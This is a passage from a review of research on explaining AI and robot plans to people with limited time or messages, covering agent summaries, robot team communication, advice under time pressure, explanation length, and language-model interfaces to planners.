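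The scores depend on which actions count as possible. If the van could also stop dead on the motorway, with a value of −130, the exit's importance would rise to 220, the highest of all. Amir and Amir acknowledge that the measure may not make sense when an agent has many possible actions, because the agent would never consider the worst one.

Forty people compared summaries of three software agents that played a version of Pac-Man. The agents had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, and the best scored about 70 per cent more points than the worst. Participants saw summaries of two agents side by side and chose one to play on their behalf, with a ten-cent bonus for picking the better player. Every summary had five clips of the same length, so only the choice of clips differed.

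With HIGHLIGHTS, the odds of choosing the better agent were about 12 times as high as with the first five clips of play, and 2.4 times as high as with five random clips. The first clips were especially misleading when people compared the best agent with the worst, apparently because the best agent took more risks early on. Cutting an explanation off when time runs out could mislead people in the same way.

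In a second experiment with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS again did better than random clips. When people compared the two weakest agents, their odds of choosing correctly were about four times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV as with the basic version.

People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. In one comparison in the first experiment, they chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but felt no more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that viewers think a short summary is sufficient because they don't know what it leaves out. A commander who receives a minimal explanation doesn't know what it leaves out either.

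*I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that summaries like these can also look the same for two agents even if one is much better overall, because both may act alike in the most important situations. And since Amir and Amir always used five clips, their results show how to choose clips but not how many to include.

In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) compared HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos with summaries written by a language model. Of 192 people, 75.5 per cent thought the text was better for understanding the agent. But when participants had to match a summary to the right agent, those with text did not do significantly better than those with video on any of the three questions, though they were significantly more confident on one.

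### When is a message worth sending?

A robot on a rescue mission has to decide whether each new discovery is worth reporting at all. Unhelkar and Shah (2016), in *ConTaCT*, designed an algorithm for teams that have a deadline and an out-of-date map. When a robot discovers something, it estimates the team's reward in three cases:

- α: it keeps its current plan and says nothing.
- β: it changes its own plan and says nothing.
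- γ: it tells its teammates and everyone replans. This estimate includes the cost of the message.

The robot picks the option with the highest estimated reward, breaking ties in favor of α, then β, then γ. To estimate rewards, it tracks what each teammate probably knows, much as a planner does with a mental model.

Suppose robots A and B must both reach an injured person. A robot loses one point for each step it takes and two for each message it sends. The team's reward is the lower of the two robots' scores. Robot A finds an unmapped gap in a wall.

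| Effect of the gap | α | β | γ | What A does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts A's route from 20 steps to 14 (B needs 12 anyway) | −20 | −14 | −16 | Uses the gap, says nothing |
| Cuts B's route from 20 steps to 13 (A needs 10 anyway) | −20 | −20 | −13 | Tells B |
| Cuts A's route from 15 to 14 and B's from 16 to 15 | −16 | −16 | −16 | Keeps its plan, says nothing |

In the last case, A would tell B if messages were free, because γ would then be −15.

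Unhelkar and Shah tested the algorithm on simulated teams, with no human participants. In one set of 50 missions, five agents crossed a grid using maps that had 30 per cent of the squares wrong, and sending messages carried no penalty.

| Policy | Successful missions | Messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Never communicate | 26 | 0 |
| ConTaCT | 35 | 43 |
| Change plans only after communicating | 39 | 112 |

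ConTaCT sent 43 messages and had nine more successes than a policy of sending none, or about one extra success for every five messages. The policy that sent the most messages sent 69 more than ConTaCT and had four more successes, or about one for every 17 additional messages. When each message carried a two-point penalty instead of none, ConTaCT sent only 29 and succeeded just as often.

Unhelkar and Shah say ConTaCT performed comparably to the talkative policy with far less communication. But the simulation's scoring deducted a million points from an agent that missed the deadline, so the talkative policy's four additional successes were worth far more than 69 messages. ConTaCT is the better choice only if messages do more harm than the scoring assumed, such as by distracting a human teammate. The researchers mention that risk but did not measure it in the simulation.

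ConTaCT decides whether to send a message but not which facts to include. Each message contains the sender's whole map, its planned route and its beliefs about where the others are, so it is closer to an MPE than to an MCE. *Decision-Making for Bidirectional Communication in Sequential Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (Unhelkar, Li and Shah, 2020) later proposed a framework that also decides what to communicate to a human partner.

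### Taking advice against the clock

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) studied single decisions in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. Participants treated imaginary aliens by working through a list of rules to find the best of five medicines. An AI system recommended a medicine and gave one symptom as the reason. It recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20 per cent of the time, and a wrong one otherwise.

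In the main experiment, 316 people had 20 minutes to treat as many aliens as they could. Some saw two timers, one for the whole session and one for the recommended 60 seconds per alien. The second turned red at zero, but people could carry on. The table gives the results without the timers first, then with them. An inferior medicine counts as half right, and the last column shows how often people's answers matched the recommendation when it was inferior or wrong.

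| Help from the AI | Accuracy | Seconds per alien | Matched poor advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% → 51% | 86 → 44 | – |
| Advice before answering | 77% → 74% | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| Advice after a first answer | 79% → 76% | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |

With timers, people who saw the advice first worked almost twice as fast. They followed poor advice much more often but lost little accuracy, because most of the advice was good. Multiplying speed by accuracy suggests that they earned credit for about 22 aliens in 20 minutes, compared with 17 for those who had to answer first. With a less reliable AI system, following advice so readily could have done more harm than good.

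The experiment gave everyone the same 20 minutes and compared people who could see a clock with people who couldn't, so it didn't test the effect of longer or shorter deadlines. An earlier experiment with 159 people switched timers on and off, and those who had worked with a timer tended to stay fast after it disappeared.

The advice always came with its reason, so the study can't show whether people under pressure read explanations less carefully. The reason was short and easy to check, yet people still accepted more poor advice when the timers were running.

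Time pressure can also make people rely less on an AI system's advice. Cao and colleagues, cited by Swaroop and colleagues, found that this usually happened when people had less time to revise an answer they had already given. A commander who sees the robot's plan before choosing a route might therefore accept it too readily, while one who has already chosen might not have time to reconsider.

### Small screens and reading time

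A small screen limits what people can read at a glance. In *Less or More*, Wang, Iuzzolino and colleagues (2025) showed 44 people short videos of daily life and used a simulated smartwatch to recommend a next action, such as opening an app. Some recommendations came with a scrollable explanation of a sentence or two, and others came with four brief entries for the user's goal, activity, location and the object in use.

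Compared with no explanation, the text added about 4.6 seconds to people's response time and the four entries added 1.9. When the four entries were always on screen, people were about seven percentage points more likely to accept a recommendation than with text or no explanation. Higher acceptance may not be an improvement, because the software had low confidence in half of its recommendations and the researchers did not measure whether people were right to accept them. Participants found the entries easier to read but wanted more detail.

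The format of an explanation matters more when time is short. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), compared with having no explanation, people took 1.9 times as long to decide when the software highlighted the important information, 3.2 times as long with a bar chart, and 4.0 times as long with text. The egg-cooker study found no significant difference between charts and text, but its participants had no need to hurry.

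*Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (2026) estimates that detailed comparisons of two robot plans would take three to seven minutes to read, and that versions condensed by a language model would take about half a minute. Nobody tested whether readers of the short versions understood the plans as well as readers of the detailed ones.

Very short explanations can be less persuasive. In *Effects of AI Explanation Length on User Trust and Acceptance*, Maehigashi and Yamada asked people to choose routes with advice from an AI system. People accepted the advice more often when the explanation was 300 or 1,000 Japanese characters long than when it was 50. Acceptance did not differ significantly between 100 and 300 characters. The choice of route was a matter of taste, so these results measure persuasion rather than the quality of people's judgement.

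*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) tested whether people could tell when a language model's answer was wrong. The estimated chance of spotting a wrong answer was 54 per cent for medium-length answers, 25 per cent for short ones and 31 per cent for long ones. The researchers grouped the answers by word count, so the medium ones may have been easier to judge for reasons other than length.

People who have plenty of time often want more detail. *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations* (Anik and Bunt, 2026), a study of 32 people, found that participants preferred detailed explanations of an AI system's training data even though these took more mental effort. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) found that people rated the fullest explanations highest overall. Some of its scenarios described urgent decisions, but participants only imagined the urgency.

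### What people learn from fuller explanations

The song-recommendation experiment that Miller describes tested what people learned. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) gave 17 people up to eight recommended songs each, with explanations on paper, and asked why the software had chosen each song. The explanations varied in soundness, which was how truthfully they described the software, and completeness, which was how much of it they described. "Coverage" is a clearer word for the second here, because a complete explanation of a plan is something different.

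The most truthful version showed examples from the software's actual method, a vote among 100 decision trees. The least truthful replaced them with a single feature, such as loudness. Participants' understanding scores depended on how many correct and incorrect statements they made about the software.

| Truthfulness | Coverage | Understanding | Trust in the explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Three of the four best scores | Mostly high |
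| Medium | Medium | Mostly among the lowest scores | Not singled out |
| High | Low | Among the lowest scores | Higher than with low truthfulness |
| Low | High | Second-highest average | The three lowest ratings |

The people who received the most information understood the software best, although Kulesza and colleagues had expected the medium version to work best. People whose explanations had high coverage were also more likely to find them worth the effort. Explanations with high truthfulness but low coverage worked badly, perhaps because people focused on complicated decision trees and neglected the rest.

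Each group had only four or five people, so one or two unusual participants could have changed the pattern. The scoring may also have favoured fuller explanations, since they gave people more correct things to say. Sessions lasted up to two hours, so the study can't show what people would have learned in two minutes.

Even a full list did not always correct people's beliefs. All the participants had a sheet showing all the information the software had about the songs, but each at some point assumed it used other information, such as the singer's tone of voice. Model reconciliation assumes that a stated fact enters the listener's model, but a person who receives an MPE may still hold false beliefs that the list should have ruled out.

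### Full, minimal or partial under a real cap

The song study supports giving fuller explanations to people who have time and need to understand a system well enough to correct it. It is weaker evidence for giving an MPE to someone who only has to approve one plan.

When the cap is too small even for an MCE, the planner has to choose a partial explanation. A PPE isn't necessarily the best choice, since the courier's dispatcher would get an empty one. Another option, based on the idea behind HIGHLIGHTS, is to show people the cases where a mistake would have the worst consequences.

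Suppose the software can send the dispatcher only one fact, and she may overrule its plan. If she learns only that the bridge is shut, she may send the van into a tunnel that is too low for it. If she learns only about the tunnel, she may still choose the bridge, but the worst likely result is that the van has to turn round. The message about the bridge does more to justify the plan because it rules out the route she prefers, but the message about the tunnel prevents the worse mistake.

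The planner would need to compare whole sets of facts, as it does when it looks for an MCE, and estimate what the person would do after hearing each set. HIGHLIGHTS scores each clip separately and sends the top few, which suits clips because one of a van braking is informative on its own. Facts about a plan are often useful only in combination. For example, telling Fetch's operator only that moving requires crouching makes a good plan look impossible.

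The AI system in the alien puzzles was often wrong, which raises a different problem. An MCE comes from the system's own model, so if that model is out of date, a dispatcher in a hurry may accept a poor plan along with a short, convincing reason for it. The puzzles don't show whether a longer explanation would help her notice the error, since every recommendation came with the same kind of reason.

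The puzzle results do suggest asking the dispatcher for her own answer first. With the timers running, people who had to answer before seeing the advice matched poor recommendations 44 per cent of the time instead of 59. The courier software could ask her which route she expects before it shows her the plan. It could then compare the plan with her route, and might need to give only one fact in reply. Answering first added about 14 seconds to each decision in the puzzles, which a dispatcher with one van could probably spare more easily than one with forty.

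## Asking a language model about a plan

A planner that picks its explanation in advance has to estimate what the listener needs to know, but in a conversation the listener can ask. The courier's dispatcher can ask about the tunnel and skip the bridge, and the planner can answer without estimating her mental model. But she has to think of the right question, and the software has to interpret it correctly.

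### Trying the alternative

Krarup and colleagues answer "why not do X?" by making the planner do X:

1. The person asks why the plan includes or omits an action, or why an action comes when it does.
2. The software turns the question into a constraint, such as "the plan must include X".
3. It adds the constraint to the planning model and runs the same planner again.
4. It checks the new plan against the original model, then shows both plans side by side with their costs and differences.
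5. The person accepts one of the plans or asks another question, which can add a further constraint.

The software forces an action into the plan by adding a new fact to the goal that only that action can make true. Krarup and colleagues call the method model restriction, because each constraint can only rule plans out.

In their example, two warehouse robots, Tom and Jerry, have to deliver two pallets. A robot must set up each shelf before a pallet can go on it, and a robot carrying a pallet can't set up a shelf. In the original plan, Tom sets up both shelves and Jerry carries both pallets, which takes 20 minutes. Tom passes the second pallet early on, so a supervisor might ask why Tom doesn't pick it up.

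With that constraint, the planner produces a 23.5-minute plan. Tom sets up shelf 6, where the pallet is, then drives to shelf 1 and sets it up, goes back for the pallet and returns to shelf 1. Jerry has to wait for Tom to leave shelf 6 before delivering the other pallet there. The supervisor learns that her idea would take three and a half minutes longer, but she has to work out the reason from the two plans.

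If the dispatcher asked "why not the tunnel?", she would learn even less from this method. No plan can take a 2.6-metre van through the tunnel, so the planner would fail to find one. Model reconciliation would give her the height limit. Krarup and colleagues leave explaining such failures to other methods.

The planner can also satisfy a request in a useless way. When asked why Tom doesn't set up shelf 4, it produces a plan that has Tom set up the shelf but never uses it. Krarup and colleagues designed a stricter version that requires the requested action to contribute to the goal. The resulting plan takes 29 minutes, and Tom puts a pallet down on shelf 4 only to pick it up again.

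They also tested the method on 840 randomly generated questions about 12 planning problems. The planner found a new plan for 754 of the questions within the time limit, which was three minutes for most problems. On average, answering a question took little longer than finding the original plan.

Some of the new plans were better than the originals. In one case, replacing a single action cut a plan's duration from 256 to 171. This can happen because planners often produce plans that aren't optimal. A person who asks "why not?" may therefore have spotted a weakness in the plan. Model reconciliation excludes this possibility because it assumes that the system's plan is optimal.

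### A language model between the person and the planner

Krarup and colleagues' interface offers a menu of question types, and the person has to fill in the names of actions. A language model could let people ask in their own words instead. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, March 2026) compared the two approaches.

Participants planned a day for a parent and two children. They could choose from 19 activities, each worth one to three points, but the family didn't have time for all of them. In each round, participants chose activities that the plan had to include. The planner then found a plan or reported that none existed, and participants could ask questions before trying another selection. They saw which activities fitted, but not the plan itself.

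The explanations were about which goals were compatible, whereas an MCE corrects a mental model. Each explanation was either a conflict or a repair. A conflict is a set of goals that the planner can't achieve together, although it could if any one of them were dropped. A repair is a set of goals to give up so that the planner can achieve the rest, and it includes no goal that the person could have kept. Every repair includes at least one goal from every conflict.

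Suppose a parent wants to go shopping (1 point), cook dinner (2 points) and take the children to a match (3 points), but dinner and the match conflict. This single conflict has two possible repairs, giving up dinner or giving up the match. Giving up dinner keeps more points. The main task in the study had 224 conflicts and 313 repairs.

The system divided the work as follows:

- The planner looked for a plan that included the chosen activities.
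- A separate algorithm computed the conflicts and repairs. The researchers ran it in advance so that participants would not have to wait.
- A language model suggested up to three questions per round, worked out what each question was asking, and put the computed answer into ordinary sentences.
- The participant decided which activities were worth keeping. Neither the planner nor the language model had the points.

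The language model was GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025. It could also translate newly invented goals into the planner's language, but the researchers turned this off so that everyone had the same task.

The system handled six types of question, which the researchers had collected in interviews at a manufacturing company. The table shows each type applied to the example.

| Situation | Question | Answer |
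|---|---|---|
| The parent insists on dinner and the match | Why is this impossible? | They clash |
| | How can I make it possible? | Give up one of them |
| The plan includes shopping and the match | Why isn't dinner included? | It clashes with the match |
| | What if I insist on dinner? | You will miss the match |
| | Can I cook dinner too? | No |
| | How can I fit dinner in? | Give up the match |

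The answers to "why isn't", "what if" and "can I" questions all use the same computed information. The person's question determines how much of it she hears, and she may hear only a single word.

Of the 131 participants, 66 used the language model. The other 65 chose from a menu of the same six question types and received answers from templates, which listed every relevant conflict or repair.

### Fifteen minutes of questions

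Participants had up to 10 minutes to practise on a smaller problem and 15 minutes for the main task. They received £4.20 plus a bonus of up to £5 that depended on their best score. They knew that the highest possible score was 27.

| | Templates | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Average best score | 20.5 | 20.8 |
| Reached the highest possible score | 9 of 65 | 10 of 66 |
| Average time (minutes) | 14.0 | 13.9 |
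| Average number of questions | 22.8 | 11.4 |

People with the language model asked half as many questions and did about equally well. They needed fewer questions partly because a single sentence could replace many clicks. For example, answering "Can I enforce any other goals while keeping the current goals enforced?" required the system to check every remaining activity. On average, people with the language model asked 11.4 questions, which led to 41.7 queries to the explanation algorithm.

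Asking fewer questions didn't save time, so the language model might help someone who can send only a few messages, such as a commander on a slow radio link, more than someone with a deadline. The experiment didn't test this, because it enforced a time limit but didn't vary it or limit the number of messages.

Participants gave the language model higher average ratings on every item of the questionnaire. The difference was statistically significant for two items, on whether the explanations helped them improve their plans and whether they made the task easier. However, participants' own scores were not detectably better.

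Participants who asked the language model more questions tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.33), while the template group showed no such pattern. Fouilhé and colleagues take this to suggest that active users benefit most from conversation. But participants chose how much to ask, and those keen to do well might have both asked more and planned more carefully.

It's also doubtful how much participants directed the conversation. People in a pilot study had struggled to come up with questions, so the researchers added suggestions. In the main study, 61.7 per cent of the 1,679 questions from the language-model group were suggestions that participants had clicked on. (This total must include questions from outside the main task, where 66 people averaging 11.4 questions would have asked only about 750.) Participants who clicked on a suggestion still chose what to hear, but from at most three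 options.

Half of the conversations ended after one question and one answer. The analysis left out anyone who never asked for an explanation, so the study doesn't show how many people would have ignored the feature.

### Reading the plan before the agent acts

Software agents can also show people a plan and wait for approval. In July 2026, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues at Microsoft reported a test of this approach in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, using an agent that builds and analyses spreadsheets. They are not the researchers who tested VizXP. Microsoft has since added a version of the feature to Excel.

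In Plan Mode, the agent asks questions about the task, then presents a plan of up to seven one-sentence steps. The user can edit the plan, ask for changes or run only the first few steps. In Act Mode, the agent starts work immediately. Each of the 24 participants did one task in each mode, such as making a household budget or choosing a holiday from a table of destinations. The planned limit was about 15 minutes per task, but the researchers allowed 20, and most participants finished within that time.

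The researchers counted the requirements that participants gave the agent, such as a category of spending or a particular chart, and noted what prompted each one. The table shows the averages per task.

| What prompted the requirement | Plan Mode | Act Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the agent | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| A question from the agent | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| Seeing the plan | 0.7 | – |
| Seeing the agent's changes to the spreadsheet | 1.3 | 3.1 |

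Plan Mode led participants to make many decisions earlier, before the work began, mostly by having the agent ask them questions. The plan itself prompted less than one requirement per task. Only ten participants changed the first plan they saw, two of them by editing it directly. However, 14 spoke favourably about being able to edit or rearrange the steps.

Plan Mode took longer than Act Mode (10.4 minutes against 8.8), but participants spent fewer turns on revisions afterwards. The finished spreadsheets had similar contents, and nearly everyone was very satisfied with them in both modes. When asked to compare the modes, participants preferred Plan Mode on almost every measure, especially for making a new spreadsheet. People who started with many requirements in mind tended to enjoy Act Mode more.

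The agent may have asked such good questions that its plans needed few changes, or participants may have approved the plans without much thought. Kumar and colleagues raise the second possibility and note that the agent's questions and plans may have steered people towards what the agent treated as important. They did not deliberately add mistakes to the plans, so the study can't show how many errors people would have caught.

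The study measured what people asked for, not what they understood. Someone who read the plan could learn that the agent was about to add a category for debt payments, and object, but would not necessarily learn why the agent had included it. The steps left out technical details, which made them easier to read but prevented readers from spotting a faulty formula.

### Showing only the differences

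People may also find it hard to say what they want until they see the alternatives. A traveller might ask for restaurants rated at least 3.8, but be happy with 3.3 if the meals were much cheaper. *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) studied how travel-planning agents could discover such trade-offs.

In one part of the study, 20 students each judged six pairs of travel plans on behalf of a traveller described in a short profile. The students saw only the stays or visits that differed between the two plans. Plan A met the traveller's original request and Plan B did not. In half the pairs, Plan B made up for this with something the traveller valued. In the other half, it offered something the profile listed as unimportant.

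| What Plan B offered | Chose B when the traveller valued the benefit | Chose B when the benefit was unimportant |
|---|---|---|
| Something better at a higher price | 15 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Something worse at a lower price | 13 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| One quality in exchange for another | 14 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Total | 42 of 60 (70%) | 11 of 60 (18%) |

Most of the students could tell a worthwhile exception from a pointless one by looking at a few lines of each plan. But the profile told them what mattered to the traveller, and the result did not affect them. Nobody saw the complete plans, so the study can't show whether the shorter comparison was easier or led to different choices.

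This format would suit the dispatcher, who doesn't need to read twice that the driver loads the parcel. It is riskier when the parts of a plan affect each other. A cheaper hotel might make the next morning's visit impractical, and someone who saw only the two hotels would miss that.

Most of the study used simulated travellers. An agent could ask each traveller questions or show them plans, up to ten in total. With the original request alone, a planner found an acceptable plan for 12 per cent of the trips. This rose to 22 per cent when the agent used all ten on questions, and to 35 per cent when it used them to show plans that broke the original request. Most of the improvement came from the first four questions or plans.

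This suggests that an agent with a limited number of messages should show an alternative early. However, the rules put questions at a disadvantage. The agent could ask whether the traveller preferred cheaper meals, but not whether cheaper meals would make up for a lower rating, which a real traveller could have answered.

### Do people prefer the plans that help them?

The students in the travel study said which plan someone would choose, but nobody took the trip. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) had people choose between plans and then use one. The plans in their system, Planorama, are step-by-step instructions for a user to follow, not explanations of what an agent will do, so the results apply only indirectly to the explanations discussed so far.

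The 126 participants worked on 300 mathematics and trivia questions, each with two plans written by a language model. They first said which plan they thought would help them more. They then received one of the two at random, saw it one step at a time, and had 180 seconds to find the answer with a calculator or a search tool. This produced 4,388 plan executions. The researchers judged a plan's helpfulness by how quickly and accurately people answered with it, after adjusting for each person's skill.

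The plan that most people preferred was also the more helpful one for 52 per cent of the mathematics questions and 55.7 per cent of the trivia questions, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

These percentages may understate how well people judged the plans. Each plan had only about seven executions, so when two plans were similarly good, chance could decide which one counted as more helpful. In a second comparison, which avoids this problem, participants were about as fast and accurate with a plan they had preferred as with one they had rejected. Because they received their plans at random, this is stronger evidence that their preferences did little to predict which plan would help them.

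One mathematics question asked how many three-point shots a basketball player averaged per game if she scored 345 points in 15 games, with four free throws and five two-point shots per game. The more helpful plan first worked out that she scored 23 points per game. Subtracting 4 points for free throws and 10 for two-point shots leaves 9, or three three-point shots. Most people preferred a plan that started with her totals for all 15 games, but only 30 per cent of those who used it answered correctly, while everyone who used the other plan did.

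People generally preferred plans with fewer steps, and for trivia they also favoured plans that repeated words from the question. Shorter trivia plans tended to be more helpful, so preferring them was justified. In mathematics, none of the features the researchers measured predicted which plan would help.

People also couldn't predict where a plan would go wrong. One trivia plan combined two searches into one, which looked efficient, but for one user the search tool returned an irrelevant page. When the researchers examined 100 failures with the least helpful plans, most happened because a person or software agent carried out a correct step badly.

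The language-model interface and Plan Mode likewise received better ratings but didn't clearly improve results. Both studies could have missed small benefits, and people may be more willing to use a tool they like. Still, asking people which explanation they prefer doesn't show which one would help them judge a plan, supervise a robot or choose an alternative, so researchers need to test people on those tasks directly.

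### Does a fluent answer give the planner's reasons?

None of these studies checked whether a language model's explanation matched the reasons the planning software had computed. Fouilhé and colleagues came closest, reviewing 100 questions and finding that the language model had correctly identified the type and topic of 91. For most of the other nine, it asked for clarification unnecessarily or treated the question as a follow-up that needed no new computation. The interface restated each question as the system had interpreted it, so participants could notice misunderstandings.

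Participants had no similar way to check the wording of the answer, and the researchers did not measure its accuracy. With 224 conflicts, the language model often had to select or summarise. A summary could be true but unhelpful if, for example, it named one conflict but left out another that would still block the plan. A participant would find this out in the next round, when the planner reported that no plan existed. The two groups' similar scores suggest that such errors did little overall harm, but the language model's convenience could have offset some of their effect.

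A dispatcher might not discover a mistake so easily. Suppose the software rules out the bridge because it is shut and the tunnel because it is too low for the van, but she reads a language model's explanation that "both direct routes are closed today". She would rightly accept the ring road as today's route, but tomorrow she might send the same van to the tunnel, where it still wouldn't fit.

A simulated traveller's comment could be true and still leave the reason behind it unclear. A language model put each traveller's hidden judgement into words. One traveller had asked for restaurants that offered few types of cuisine, and also disliked fast food. When a plan included fast food, the traveller commented that "the cuisine isn't really what I'm looking for". An agent could easily have taken this as a complaint about the number of cuisines.

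Even a perfectly worded conflict proves only that two activities don't fit together, not how the planner arrived at its plan or why it chose that plan over others that would work. Krarup and colleagues say their comparisons can't answer questions about the planning process either. If a person's suggestion leads to a faster plan, the planner can't have rejected that plan for being slower, and it may never have considered it.

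The spreadsheet agent used one agent to write the plan and another, based on the same language model, to carry it out. It had no separate planner whose reasons anyone could consult. The researchers did not report how closely the second agent followed the plan.

People may not notice a bad explanation just by reading it. For one Planorama question, everyone preferred a neatly structured plan that led to the wrong answer over a correct one that ended with an unnecessary instruction to round the result. A language model's explanation could also be tidy but wrong. Printing the computed reason next to the model's sentence would be a simple safeguard. For the dispatcher, the reason could be as short as "bridge: shut; tunnel: 2-metre limit".
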